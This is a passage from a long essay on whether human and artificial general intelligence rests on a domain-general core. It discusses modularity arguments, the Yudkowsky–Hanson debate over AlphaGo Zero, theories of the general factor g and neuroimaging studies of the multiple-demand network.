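Even open modules seem to need something to assign them work. Cosmides and Tooby argue that reasoning about bargains and reasoning about threats require different rules, because a bargain takes effect only if both sides agree, while one person can make a threat alone. Suppose each kind of reasoning has its own module. "If you mow my lawn, I'll pay you" should go to the bargain module, and "If you touch my car, I'll call the police" to the threat module. A mechanism that sorts these sentences has to handle both kinds, so it is more general than either module. If the sorter is also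 a pair of specialists, they need another sorter. Fodor argued that this regress ends only with a mechanism general enough to handle everything.

Barrett and Kurzban answer that a mind doesn't always need a separate mechanism to send each input to the right specialised part. For example, light and sound both reach the eyes and the ears, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound, so nothing has to direct them.

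*Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (Barrett, 2005) extends this idea to thought by comparing modules with enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. Many kinds of enzyme share one pool of molecules, and each has a site that fits only certain molecules. When a suitable molecule arrives, the enzyme changes it and releases the product, which another enzyme may pick up. Modules could work on a shared pool of information in the same way. They could also tag information, as enzymes tag molecules, and so change how other modules treat it.

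Several modules might be able to process the same information, but the brain does not have enough energy to run them all. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and Relevance*, proposes that they compete for it. An input that meets a module's conditions gives that module some initial activation, and only the modules that win enough energy finish their work. If the competition is set up well, the mind will usually direct its effort to relevant information, even though no part of it calculates relevance. Sperber compares this to the invisible hand, economists' image for how a market produces a useful result that nobody planned.

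These replies answer the regress, which arises only if information has to travel to the right module along a fixed route. They are less convincing about how a module recognises its inputs. Light can be distinguished from sound by its physical properties, and a molecule can be recognised by its shape. But suppose someone says, "Come to my office and I'll show you the photographs." This could be an offer or the start of blackmail, depending on who is speaking, what the photographs show and perhaps what happened last week. To recognise a threat, the threat module would need a great deal of information about people and their histories, and so would the bargain module. An earlier process could tag the sentence as a threat, but then that process would have to work out what the speaker meant.

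*Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) also concludes that the model avoids the regress only by taking on serious drawbacks. One is that it may bring back a kind of core. Every module takes information from the pool and returns its results there, whatever the subject. If losing the pool would leave a person with many skills and no way to combine them, the pool is a domain-general mechanism that general intelligence depends on. It would be a very different core from the one Ruthenis has in mind, though, because it doesn't take a goal and return a plan. A system could therefore have one without having any goals.

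### Combining thoughts and acting on them

Once modules have their inputs, something still has to join their results into a single thought. Carruthers argues that language does this. People can talk about any subject, so the language system must already receive information from the other modules, and grammar lets it combine that information in one sentence.

Carruthers's main evidence comes from experiments on finding things in a rectangular room. Experimenters show a rat where food is, turn the rat around until it loses its bearings, and put it back. A corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right has an exact match diagonally opposite, and the rat searches the two equally often. It does this even when a strong scent or a pattern on one wall distinguishes the two corners. Children under about six make the same mistake even when one wall is brightly coloured. Adults normally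 don't, but they do if they have to repeat speech aloud during the task, though not if they have to repeat a complicated rhythm. Carruthers infers that adults use language to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall.

The contrast with rhythm is good evidence that language helps adults with this task, but it falls far short of showing that language joins every kind of thought. Carruthers himself mentions a man with severely damaged grammar who could still find the fault in a complex machine. Finding it may have required only one kind of reasoning, but his success doesn't suggest that the parts of his mind had stopped sharing information.

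Carruthers also has to explain how a modular mind decides what to do. He describes a simple module that takes the strongest current desire and searches for a belief about what would satisfy it. Suppose a thirsty animal believes that being at the river would let it drink. It isn't at the river, so the module searches for a way to get there and finds the belief that the path leads to the river. The animal can follow the path now, so it does. If the chain of beliefs gets too long, the module stops searching and moves on to the next strongest desire.

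This module accepts beliefs on any subject, but Carruthers counts it as a module because it can do very little with them. It can link one "if" belief to another but cannot combine two beliefs with "and". It can still start from any desire and work backwards to an action, which makes it a small version of Wentworth's retargetable planner. The two camps are therefore closer here than their labels suggest, and differ mainly about how much of human intelligence lies in the planner and how much in the systems that supply it with beliefs. Carruthers admits that human practical reasoning is far less restricted than this module and that explaining it is hard.

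The planner also has no goals of its own. Separate systems produce desires for food, company or a particular partner, and the planner acts on whichever is strongest. Carruthers finds the same basic arrangement in insects. A desert ant that has stored the direction and distance of some food can use this information to carry a piece home or to come back for more. If he is right, agency evolved long before general intelligence and is far more common, which is a serious difficulty for the claim that generality and goal-directedness arrive together. Coherent agency requires something more, because an animal that always follows its strongest desire will drop a plan as soon as another desire becomes stronger.

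### Why nobody needs a physics module

Defenders of specialised parts accept that people did not evolve a physics module or what Yudkowsky calls a "Car Design Cortex". They compare the mind to a toolbox, which has no tool for building wardrobes but does have a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, each of which does a small task within many jobs. The toolbox is general because its tools cover most of these tasks and because people can combine them. Cosmides and Tooby similarly think that chess, programming and statistics draw on a mixture of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, and they add that most people do these things badly.

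Suppose a girl with 25 metres of rope wants to know whether it will reach the water in a well. She drops a stone and hears a splash two seconds later. She remembers a rule from school, that a falling object covers about five metres multiplied by the square of the time in seconds:

5 × 2² = 20 metres

A woman drops a stone into a well to find out whether her rope will reach the water. Her understanding of solid objects leads her to expect the stone to fall until it hits something. She hears the splash, her sense of time measures the delay, and language has preserved the rule for working out the depth from that delay. Her number skills do the sum, and her spatial sense compares the answer with the rope, which is long enough. None of these abilities is specific to physics. She uses the same arithmetic to share a bill and the same hearing to tell when a bath is nearly full.

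A few specialised tools can be combined into many procedures. Ten tools used in sequences of five, with repeats allowed, give 100,000 possible procedures, and an eleventh tool raises that to 161,051. So a mind might handle a vast range of problems with a modest number of parts, and adding one more might make it much more general.

But most of those procedures are useless, and something has to find the right one. Cosmides and Tooby used this problem, combinatorial explosion, as an argument against general mechanisms. In the well example, the rule taught in school solves the problem because it specifies what to measure and what to do with the result. The toolbox therefore explains how people use physics much better than how they discover it. When Galileo worked out that the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time, nobody had given him the procedure. A defender of specialised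 parts can appeal to accumulated culture, as cfoster0 did to explain the gap between humans and other animals. That explanation is plausible for crafts that improve through small accidents, but less plausible for an insight that one person reaches after an afternoon's thought.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing about a related question, whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely because he expected capable AI to need many components and a lot of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how to build a mind would matter far more.

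In 2017 the AI company DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go after playing against itself for three days. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero needed only one network, with no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from, and it was stronger than every earlier version. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind made a better player without using any of it. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from other companies. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but he thought even narrow AI should not have advanced this way if progress really depended on many components and much shared knowledge.

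Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was a welcome addition. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and he saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool they would need. He thought the best evidence about broad intelligence would come from broad systems, and the main example at the time, the human brain, looked complicated to him.

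Hanson's argument was stronger in this exchange. In Go the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times. Those conditions suit a single method unusually well. AlphaGo Zero also kept a procedure for searching possible moves alongside its network, so even this simple system had two parts with different jobs. The system did show that one learning method could replace a great deal of specialised knowledge, which is evidence against the view that programmers must always supply that knowledge by hand.

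*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, checks both men's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, which Hanson thought promising, but Hanson was right that computing power was important and that an improvement to one AI system would often help others.

The review found the dispute about accumulated knowledge harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to start learning, and GPT-4 learned from a significant share of everything people have written. The success of language models built around one large network seems to support Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that he had argued for something like it against Hanson and had used the car design example. The review did not find that example in the text of the debate. It found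 a prediction that an AI with human-level ability in one difficult field would be able to learn many others, but the prediction did not specify how simple such an AI would be. One commenter still thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on general architectures, and Hanson on computing power and heavy investment.

Yudkowsky and Hanson may each have been partly right. Developers did not have to design a separate module for each subject, much as Yudkowsky expected, but their models need an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected. A network with a simple design can still contain many specialised mechanisms once it has learned that knowledge.

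## The case that generality lies in learning or coordination

The human mind may have developed in a similar way. As defenders of specialised parts think, an adult could have separate mechanisms for recognising faces, understanding sentences and doing sums, but without having inherited any of them. Generality would then lie in the process that built these mechanisms, or in the pattern of connections between them, and the adult brain would have no general part.

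### A general learner

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong essay, presents the learning version as almost the opposite of the evolved modules that Cosmides and Tooby describe. A universal learning machine starts with a rough layout, a way of scoring outcomes and a procedure for learning from experience, and has to learn nearly everything else, including language and logic.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a more detailed version in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. He says a part of the brain learns from scratch if it is no use to the animal until it has learned something, like a memory stick before anyone saves a file on it. He thinks this is true of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which make up about 90 per cent of the human brain. The brainstem and hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth. Mice, for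 example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run away.

On this account, evolution still contributes a great deal: the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and sometimes a standard for the learner to meet. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but has no instructions for singing. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, yet people would call its song instinctive.

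Learning from scratch isn't enough to make a learner general. Byrnes notes that 50,000 parts of the cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms and still fit his definition of learning from scratch. Generality also depends on cortical uniformity, the claim that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Some of the evidence for this is that the cortex has three layers of cells in some areas and six in others, with a fairly continuous gradation between them. If the three-layer and six-layer areas ran unrelated algorithms, the areas in between should be useless, just as a program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic problems would be.

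Byrnes also argues that the genome is too small to specify the fine wiring of the cerebellum. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or about 8 billion bits, which is less than a fifth of a bit per granule cell even if it specifies nothing else. The fine wiring is therefore probably random, and whatever receives the mixed signals has to learn what they mean. The argument is persuasive for the cerebellum, but Byrnes says that people can live independently and hold down a job without one. His extension of the argument to similar cells in the cortex is more relevant to general intelligence.

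Newborns offer a more direct test, because a cortex that learns from scratch cannot explain any skill a baby has before learning. The test is hard to run. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, and even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn.

### Rewired and damaged brains

The most famous evidence for a general learner comes from ferrets. In newborn animals, surgeons destroyed part of the area where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles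 and to particular directions of movement, which *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* describes as normally characteristic of visual cortex.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a later experiment in which researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the ordinary visual pathway made little difference to their performance. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped detecting light on the affected side but could still detect sound, so the auditory cortex had been helping them to see.

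But the task only required the ferrets to notice a light. Makin and Krakauer argue that auditory and visual cortex share a basic circuit, so either can do such a simple job, and that it is an open question whether frontal cortex could have done it. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that the rewired ferrets also saw less well than normal ones. The experiments are good evidence that different sensory areas process their inputs in similar ways, but much weaker evidence for a procedure that can learn anything.

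Blind people provide a natural version of the experiment. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds, and magnetic stimulation of it doubled the number of errors that blind readers made, compared with stimulation aimed at empty air. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because stimulating the visual cortex disrupted reading more than stimulating the area that handles touch from the reading hand. The effects of a magnetic pulse also spread to other brain areas. Later work found the changes mostly in higher visual areas, at least some of which respond to touch even in sighted people. Blindness may therefore strengthen an existing ability.

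Most babies who have strokes around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities, though they should recover well if any area of cortex could learn any function. Language is a partial exception, because some children with early damage to the left hemisphere go on to speak normally using matching areas on the right. But those areas already contribute to language in most people, so this too looks more like strengthening an existing ability than learning a new one.

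Surgeons sometimes remove an entire hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* reports that patients may lead full lives afterward, and that those who have the operation early recover better. They still lose half of their visual field, and touch in the opposite hand remains poor. Some of the improvement may come from removing a diseased hemisphere that was interfering with the healthy one.

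The best of these outcomes show that a person can talk, learn and reason with half the usual amount of cortex, but not that a person can do so without a core. Assem and colleagues found ten candidate core areas in each hemisphere, so a patient who loses one hemisphere still has a complete set of ten in the other.

Another objection to a general learner is that specialised brain areas lie in almost the same places in everyone. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* concedes that this seems to favour innate modules. But a general learner would also produce similar maps if genes fixed the main wiring, because signals from the eyes would arrive at the same place in every brain. The shared layout is compatible with either view. The limited recovery of damaged brains is a more serious problem, at least for the view that every part of the cortex is equally ready to learn anything.

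### What the learner builds

Even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't refute the whole core view, because slow learning doesn't explain how Ruthenis's noughts-and-crosses player can reason from the rules within an hour. Perhaps she learned to reason that way, as people learn to read, but then she has used a general ability to learn to acquire a general ability to reason, so an adult can have a core without having been born with one.

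*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* comes close to saying this. To explain how people move information between specialised areas, it describes the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, as a central processor that learns to control the cortex. Such a controller could itself be a domain-general core, as could the shared pool of information in Barrett's enzyme model.

The learning view separates generality from goals more cleanly. A universal learning machine has a learning procedure and a way of scoring outcomes, and a designer could change either without changing the other. Byrnes similarly places innate drives in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, and general learning elsewhere.

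The separation makes it hard to give an AI of this kind a specific goal, though. Someone who wants it to cure Alzheimer's disease has to connect its motivation to its concept of the disease, which the AI will have stored somewhere among its unlabelled knowledge or may not have learned yet. Byrnes thinks evolution faced the same problem, since the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent the idea of having descendants.

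### A general factor without a core

If there is no core, something else has to explain the positive correlations behind g. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson generated artificial test scores with dice and showed that they could correlate in the same way without any general process. His idea, now known as sampling theory, is that each test draws on a large sample of the mind's many small processes, and that scores on any two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

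Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes of equal importance, each of which works better in some people than in others. Every test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. A second test will use about 60 per cent of the 60 processes that the first one used, which is 36. The correlation between the two tests is the shared part divided by the whole:

36 / 60 = 0.6

A psychologist who gave people 20 such tests would find a strong general factor, accounting for about 60 per cent of the differences between people on each test. But the chance that even one of the 100 processes is used in all 20 tests is less than half of one per cent. To match the 40 to 50 per cent found with real tests, each test would have to use 40 to 50 of the processes.

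A core could produce the same correlations, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of mind. If one general process accounted for 60 per cent of the differences in scores on every test, and abilities unique to each test accounted for the rest, any two tests would again correlate at 0.6. But on Thomson's account, a vocabulary test and a shape puzzle would each have to use nearly half of everything the mind can do, which is hard to reconcile with injuries as selective as KF's.

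Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, doesn't need the tests to share any processes. Abilities start out independent but help one another to grow. A child who reads well, for example, finds it easier to follow a mathematics textbook, and the practice in following an argument later improves her reading. With only two abilities, the levels they finally reach are

x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂

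x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁

where K is the level that each ability would reach without help and M is the strength of the help. If M is 0.2, a child who would have reached 100 in reading and 50 in arithmetic ends up at about 115 and 73. Now take many children whose two K values are unrelated and vary equally. The correlation between their final abilities is

2M / (1 + M²) = 0.4 / 1.04 ≈ 0.38

So two abilities that start out unrelated can become substantially correlated if each modestly improves the other. It is less certain whether such effects are widespread. People who train their memory, for instance, usually improve much more on similar memory tasks than on anything else. But a few weeks of exercises may be a poor guide to the effects of ten years at school.

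A property shared by every part of the brain could also produce a general factor. Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, argues that the differences between people come mainly from how fast they process information. One way to measure this is to flash up two lines and ask which is longer. The exposure time a person needs to answer reliably correlates at about 0.5 with IQ, so it accounts for about a quarter of the differences in IQ. Such speed would help with every task, but it is a property of all the mechanisms, not an additional mechanism. Critics reply that even this simple task may partly measure how well people choose a strategy.

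Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, comes closest of these accounts to including a domain-general core. In this theory, every test needs some specialised processes and some executive ones, which control attention and keep information in mind. Many different tests use the same executive processes, and strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a woman's spatial skills are good enough for 90 per cent of a set of puzzles, but her executive processes are good enough for only half of them. If the two are independent, she will solve about 45 per cent of the puzzles, and perfect spatial skills would raise that only to 50 per cent.

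On this theory, g summarises the effects of several executive processes and is not itself one of them. Anderson describes findings that fit this theory, from a study in which Akira Miyake and colleagues divided executive functioning into suppressing unwanted responses, switching between tasks and updating working memory. The three functions correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.63, but a model that kept them separate fitted the data best. A defender of the core view could reasonably answer that they mostly meant a small set of processes that nearly every difficult task requires, and Kovacs and Conway deny only that this set is a single mechanism.

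Because there are so many possible explanations, neither g nor the positive correlations among AI models' scores on different benchmarks can be strong evidence for a core. But the theories of g explain why some people do better than others, and explain little about how anyone works out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Coordination across the whole brain

Psychologist Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory tries to explain both. It attributes general intelligence to how the whole brain is organised for communication. The University of Illinois explained in *Study: Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence* (2022) that strong connections between busy hubs support familiar kinds of problem-solving, while weaker connections let people adapt to new ones. Barbey's team tested the theory on 297 undergraduates that year.

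Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and two colleagues published a larger test in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes the method. The team used data from 831 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans and test scores. They combined scans of the physical tracts between brain regions with scans of brain activity at rest, and estimated how much information each connection could carry. Then they used machine learning to predict each person's general intelligence from the connections, and checked the results in another 145 people.

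A brain has far more connections than the study had participants, so a program could easily find patterns that predict intelligence only by luck. Wilcox said in an interview, Our Narratives' *Ramsey Wilcox*, that the team guarded against this by testing each model on people whose data it had not learned from.

The results supported the theory's four main predictions:

- Connections across the whole brain predicted intelligence better than those of any single network.
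- In people with higher scores, the weak connections that helped with prediction covered longer distances, and the strong ones were shorter.
- Higher scores went with more "modal control", a measure of how well a region can push the brain into states that are difficult to reach.
- Higher scores also went with a more "small-world" brain, which has tightly connected local clusters and short routes between them.

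Such predictions are far from precise. Resting scans of 884 adults from the same project predicted about 20 per cent of the variance in general intelligence. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, with nearly 39,000 participants, found that the strongest associations between g and the brain's physical connections approached 0.3, about the same as for brain size. The advantage of whole-brain models is also weaker evidence against a core than it looks. A whole-brain model can use all the information available to a single-network model, and more, so it might predict better even if that network were mainly responsible for general intelligence.

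The small-world result looks doubtful. Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues examined resting brain scans from 5,937 children and 847 adults. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of their nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness and overall efficiency, had a meaningful relationship with intelligence. The adults came from the Human Connectome Project, as Wilcox's main sample did, so a difference in participants is unlikely to explain the conflict. A difference in method might explain it, because Molloy's team did not include the physical tracts.

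Molloy's team did find that the connections of individual regions predicted intelligence. Measures of these regional patterns had 36 to 39 per cent of the predictive power of a complete map of connections. The predictive regions included the tips of the temporal lobes and the cerebellum, where most people would not expect to find a core. The evidence that differences in intelligence have a widely distributed basis is therefore stronger than the evidence that they depend on any overall property of the network.

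### Whether the hubs are a core

The third prediction is that regions that regulate the rest of the network play an important role. Wilcox's example in the Our Narratives interview is a set of hubs in the frontal and parietal lobes. These hubs communicate more with a network for inward thought when someone recalls a memory, then quickly switch to a network that directs attention outwards when the person has to watch their surroundings. A mechanism that recruits the right specialized networks for each new task seems very like a core.

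Wilcox distinguishes coordination from executive control by comparing the brain to a house. Coordination is like the layout of the pipes, which determines where water can go, and executive control is like the tap, which determines where it does go. The distinction is useful but doesn't settle the matter, because hubs that change their partners to suit the task act like the tap.

Modal control is a questionable way to locate such hubs. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, found that it predicted general intelligence about as well as a much simpler measure, the total strength of a region's connections. Under the standard formula, the two measures are mathematically related, and modal control is highest where connections are weakest. A region with high modal control may therefore be nothing like a hub in the ordinary sense.

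Ng and colleagues also tested the theory's claim that modal control is especially important for fluid intelligence, and the ability to reach easy states for accumulated knowledge. Each measure predicted both abilities about equally well. They then compared the regions that helped predict g with the multiple-demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions that become more active when tasks of many kinds get harder. The overlap was statistically significant in only 5 of 21 comparisons.

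The hubs may be a core, but this research can't show that they are. They serve many kinds of task, as a core must, but there are several of them, and nobody has shown that they carry out one procedure. Most importantly, a correlation between hubs and test scores doesn't show whether a person could reason without them.

### Planning as something people learn from each other

Wilcox's hubs and the central processor in the universal learning machine are both compatible with a built-in planner. A more radical view is that humans have no built-in planner, and that what looks like long-term planning is a large collection of separate habits people pick up from one another. For example, a school-leaver may apply to university because her teachers and friends expect it and people like her apply in the autumn, even though she seems to be pursuing a career four years away.

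This view offers an explanation of how people learn to act for delayed rewards. A man who orders a cake by phone for next Saturday gets his reward a week later. A brain that learns by strengthening whatever it did just before a reward would have trouble connecting the two. But he doesn't need to make the connection himself if he grew up with people who ordered cakes in advance. Over many generations, people copied the habits of those who did well, and habits that served some goal were more likely to survive. Human behaviour could therefore be more goal-directed than the thinking behind it.

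In that case, agency would be a product of culture and quite separate from general intelligence. An animal could learn as well as a human but care much less about the approval of others. It might become very good at getting what it wants from its immediate surroundings without ever planning for next year.

The evidence for this view is mostly introspection, an unreliable guide to how the mind works. The view also has trouble explaining people like Benito, who handled a string of one-off jobs in Wentworth's example. He had probably learned from others how to make a list, ring round and ask for favours. But he still had to choose among these habits and fit them to a new problem, which is the work Wentworth assigns to a planner.

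A weaker version is more plausible. People may be able to plan a few steps ahead without much help, but rely on others to keep them working towards the same goal for months. Deadlines, promises, job titles and parents' expectations bring people back to goals they would otherwise have dropped. If so, a general planner could be part of human nature, while coherent agency depended largely on society. An AI system might then plan very well and still drift from one goal to another, unless it had learned similar habits or its developers had given it a substitute for these social pressures.

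## Whether the human brain has a domain-general network

If people have a general planner, some part of the brain might become more active whenever a problem gets harder, whatever its subject. The multiple-demand (MD) network, named by the Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan, does roughly this. It is the best candidate for a domain-general core found so far in the human brain. But "domain-general" could mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

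### Finding the network

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. To look for a domain-general region, researchers subtract the scan of an easy task from the scan of a harder version, and repeat this with unrelated tasks. The subtraction removes activity that both versions share, such as that involved in looking at a screen and pressing a button. In 2000 Duncan and Adrian Owen reviewed results of this kind and found that very different tasks activated the same frontal regions.

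Most of the early evidence came from averages across people, which was a serious weakness. Suppose arithmetic activates one spot in Anna's brain and spatial memory activates another a centimetre away, while in Ben's brain the spots are reversed. In the average of the two brains, both tasks seem to activate both spots, although neither person has a spot that responds to both tasks.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher avoided this problem in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013) by looking for overlap inside each person's brain. All 40 volunteers read sentences and strings of made-up words, and after each one said whether a particular word had appeared in it. The made-up words were harder, so the researchers marked the places in each brain that responded more to them. They then measured the same places during six other tasks, with 13 to 16 volunteers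 on each. In three, people added small or large numbers, remembered four or eight locations, or remembered four or eight digits. In the other three, they had to hold back an obvious response, for example by naming the colour of the letters when the word "blue" appeared in green.

Most of the 18 regions they examined responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. But the tips of the temporal lobes showed no effect of difficulty in any of the six other tasks, and language regions showed little or none. The same three researchers had already found, in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012), that Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe known for its role in speech, contains language-selective regions next to domain-general ones.

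The current map of the network comes from Assem and colleagues. They divided each hemisphere's cortex into 180 areas, with borders drawn separately for each person, and found 27 areas that responded in all three of their comparisons. Ten of these make up the core, and the other 17, which were less active, are called the penumbra. The core areas lie far apart, but their activity rises and falls together more closely than the penumbra's, even when people are resting. When the researchers split most of the volunteers into two groups, they found 24 of the 27 areas again in one group and 25 in the other.

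One of the three comparisons was between doing sums and listening to stories, which differ in much more than difficulty. This comparison was still useful because the volunteers heard the sums, while the other two tasks used pictures. An area that responds in all three comparisons is unlikely to be purely visual.

### What the network might do

In *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain*, Duncan describes intelligent behaviour as a kind of mental program, in which people reach a goal by putting together a series of smaller tasks. The MD network helps to define each task, focuses on what it requires, and quickly reorganises itself for the next one. Duncan compares this to symbolic AI, in which programs solve problems through explicit, structured steps.

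The woman whose new job now starts three weeks early needs different facts at each step of working out what this will cost her. First she needs only the dates, which tell her that she will pay for two flats for three weeks. Then she needs the new flat's rent, £250 a week, which makes the extra cost £750. Then she needs her savings. At each step, most of what she knows would get in the way, including the £200 a week she pays for her current flat. If she attaches that figure to the new flat by mistake, she gets £600. She therefore has to select the right facts and bind each one to its role. Assem and colleagues propose that the MD network does both, drawing on many other brain systems.

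That is a coordinating role. Her knowledge of rents and multiplication could be stored elsewhere in the brain, and the network would bring it together during each step. If the network stored skills, the part that held arithmetic should be quiet while she remembered a row of locations, but the scans show mostly the same regions active in both tasks.

Duncan also rejects the idea that particular frontal regions have fixed functions such as inhibition or task switching. In a talk summary on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, he argues that behaviour is directed by a model of the current situation, which extends across the whole brain with the MD network at its centre. This puts him somewhere between the core view and the coordination view, because in his account every demanding task uses the MD network, but the network would have nothing to work on without the rest of the brain.

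Like Wentworth's planner, the network needs a goal, but that goal can come from outside it. In these experiments, the researchers' instructions set the goal, and the volunteers needed to remember it only until the scan ended.

### What its activity encodes

If the network assembles what each step of a task needs, its activity should reflect the details of the task. To test this, researchers train a program to identify, for example, which of two button-pressing rules a person was following during a brain scan. They then test it on new scans, where guessing would be right half the time.

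Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026), in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, used a task of this kind to find out when information reaches the network. Volunteers saw a shape in one of four positions and pressed one of four buttons, following a rule indicated by a coloured cue. The researchers combined functional MRI from 30 people, which shows where brain activity happens, with magnetic field recordings from another group, which show its timing much more precisely. Visual areas first encoded which side of the screen the shape was on. Later the MD network encoded the rule and the shape's exact position on that side, which was the difficult part.

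Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues review earlier work that connects this activity to behaviour. When volunteers pressed the wrong button, the network also held the wrong information. Magnetic stimulation of a region in the right frontal lobe affected how strongly the rest of the network favoured relevant over irrelevant information. The stimulation result is better evidence for Duncan's account than activity alone, because the researchers interfered with one region and saw an effect elsewhere.

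Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024), in *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, compared three tasks in 37 people. In one, they looked for a picture that matched the one shown three places earlier. In another, they switched between two ways of sorting pictures, and in the third they sometimes had to stop themselves from responding. Each task used both faces and buildings. Activity in the MD network differed strongly between tasks and much less between faces and buildings. Activity in visual areas and some regions beside the core distinguished faces from buildings better. These results fit the idea that the MD network mainly processes what to do with a picture.

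They also tested whether the network encodes combinations, as it should if it binds things together. Suppose one spot's activity rises by 2 units in the memory task and by 1 unit for faces. If the two effects add up, a face in the memory task raises it by 3 units. If the spot encoded the combination, its response would differ from that sum. Neurons in the frontal lobes of monkeys often respond this way, but the human scans showed mostly simple addition.

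Simple addition is not enough for binding, because a red square next to a blue circle would produce the same total as a red circle next to a blue square. The result doesn't refute Duncan, because one measurement in a scan covers tens of thousands of neurons and could average away what each of them encodes. Still, human scans support his claim about binding much less than his claim about selection.

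Monkeys may have a similar network. In a 2026 study, researchers scanned 34 people and two macaques as they moved their eyes through a maze on a screen, either choosing a route to a remembered goal or following a route with no choices. In the people, choosing a route activated the usual MD regions and some neighbouring ones. Choosing a route also activated several regions in the macaques that seemed to correspond to these, but the macaques had one large patch of activity on the side of the frontal lobe where people have several separate ones. Only one macaque showed activity in the parietal lobe. Because the study used only one task, it cannot show that the monkeys' regions are domain-general.

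If macaques have this network, its presence alone cannot explain why people can build aircraft and macaques cannot. The human version might be larger or more finely divided, or it might have more to coordinate, including language and what people have learned through it.

### What averages hide

In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026) tested the map again with much longer scans of individual people. They scanned ten people for about two hours each at rest and six hours during tasks. They focused on the lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer side of the front of the brain, and mapped its networks separately for each person.

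In the usual averaged map, the frontoparietal network, which includes the prefrontal parts of the MD core, covers 36 per cent of this area, and much of the network there forms one large block. In the ten individuals, the network covered 25 per cent on average, and only one person had the large block. In the others, patches of other networks often divided it. Some of these patches responded to language, some to thinking about other people's minds, and some to remembering or imagining events.

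The borders between the networks were sharp. In four people, a patch of the language network lay inside the area labeled frontoparietal on the averaged map. This patch responded to language but not to a spatial memory task, while the frontoparietal cortex beside it responded to the spatial memory task but not to language. Because the patches are in different places in different people, averaging blurs them into what appears to be one large domain-general region.

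But Ladwig and colleagues found evidence for a domain-general network when they gave the same people eight demanding tasks involving memory, attention and conflicting responses. Patterns of activity for different tasks correlated at 0.58 within one person, while patterns for the same task correlated at only 0.27 between people. So one person's pattern for remembering sounds looks more like that person's pattern for a number puzzle than like someone else's pattern for remembering sounds. The network is real, although averaging misled researchers about its size and shape.

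Other scans of individuals support this. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* mapped 15 people and found that the frontoparietal network responded to a heavier memory load whether they were remembering faces, letters, words or scenes. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* found that neighbouring regions for language and for remembering events barely responded to the load.

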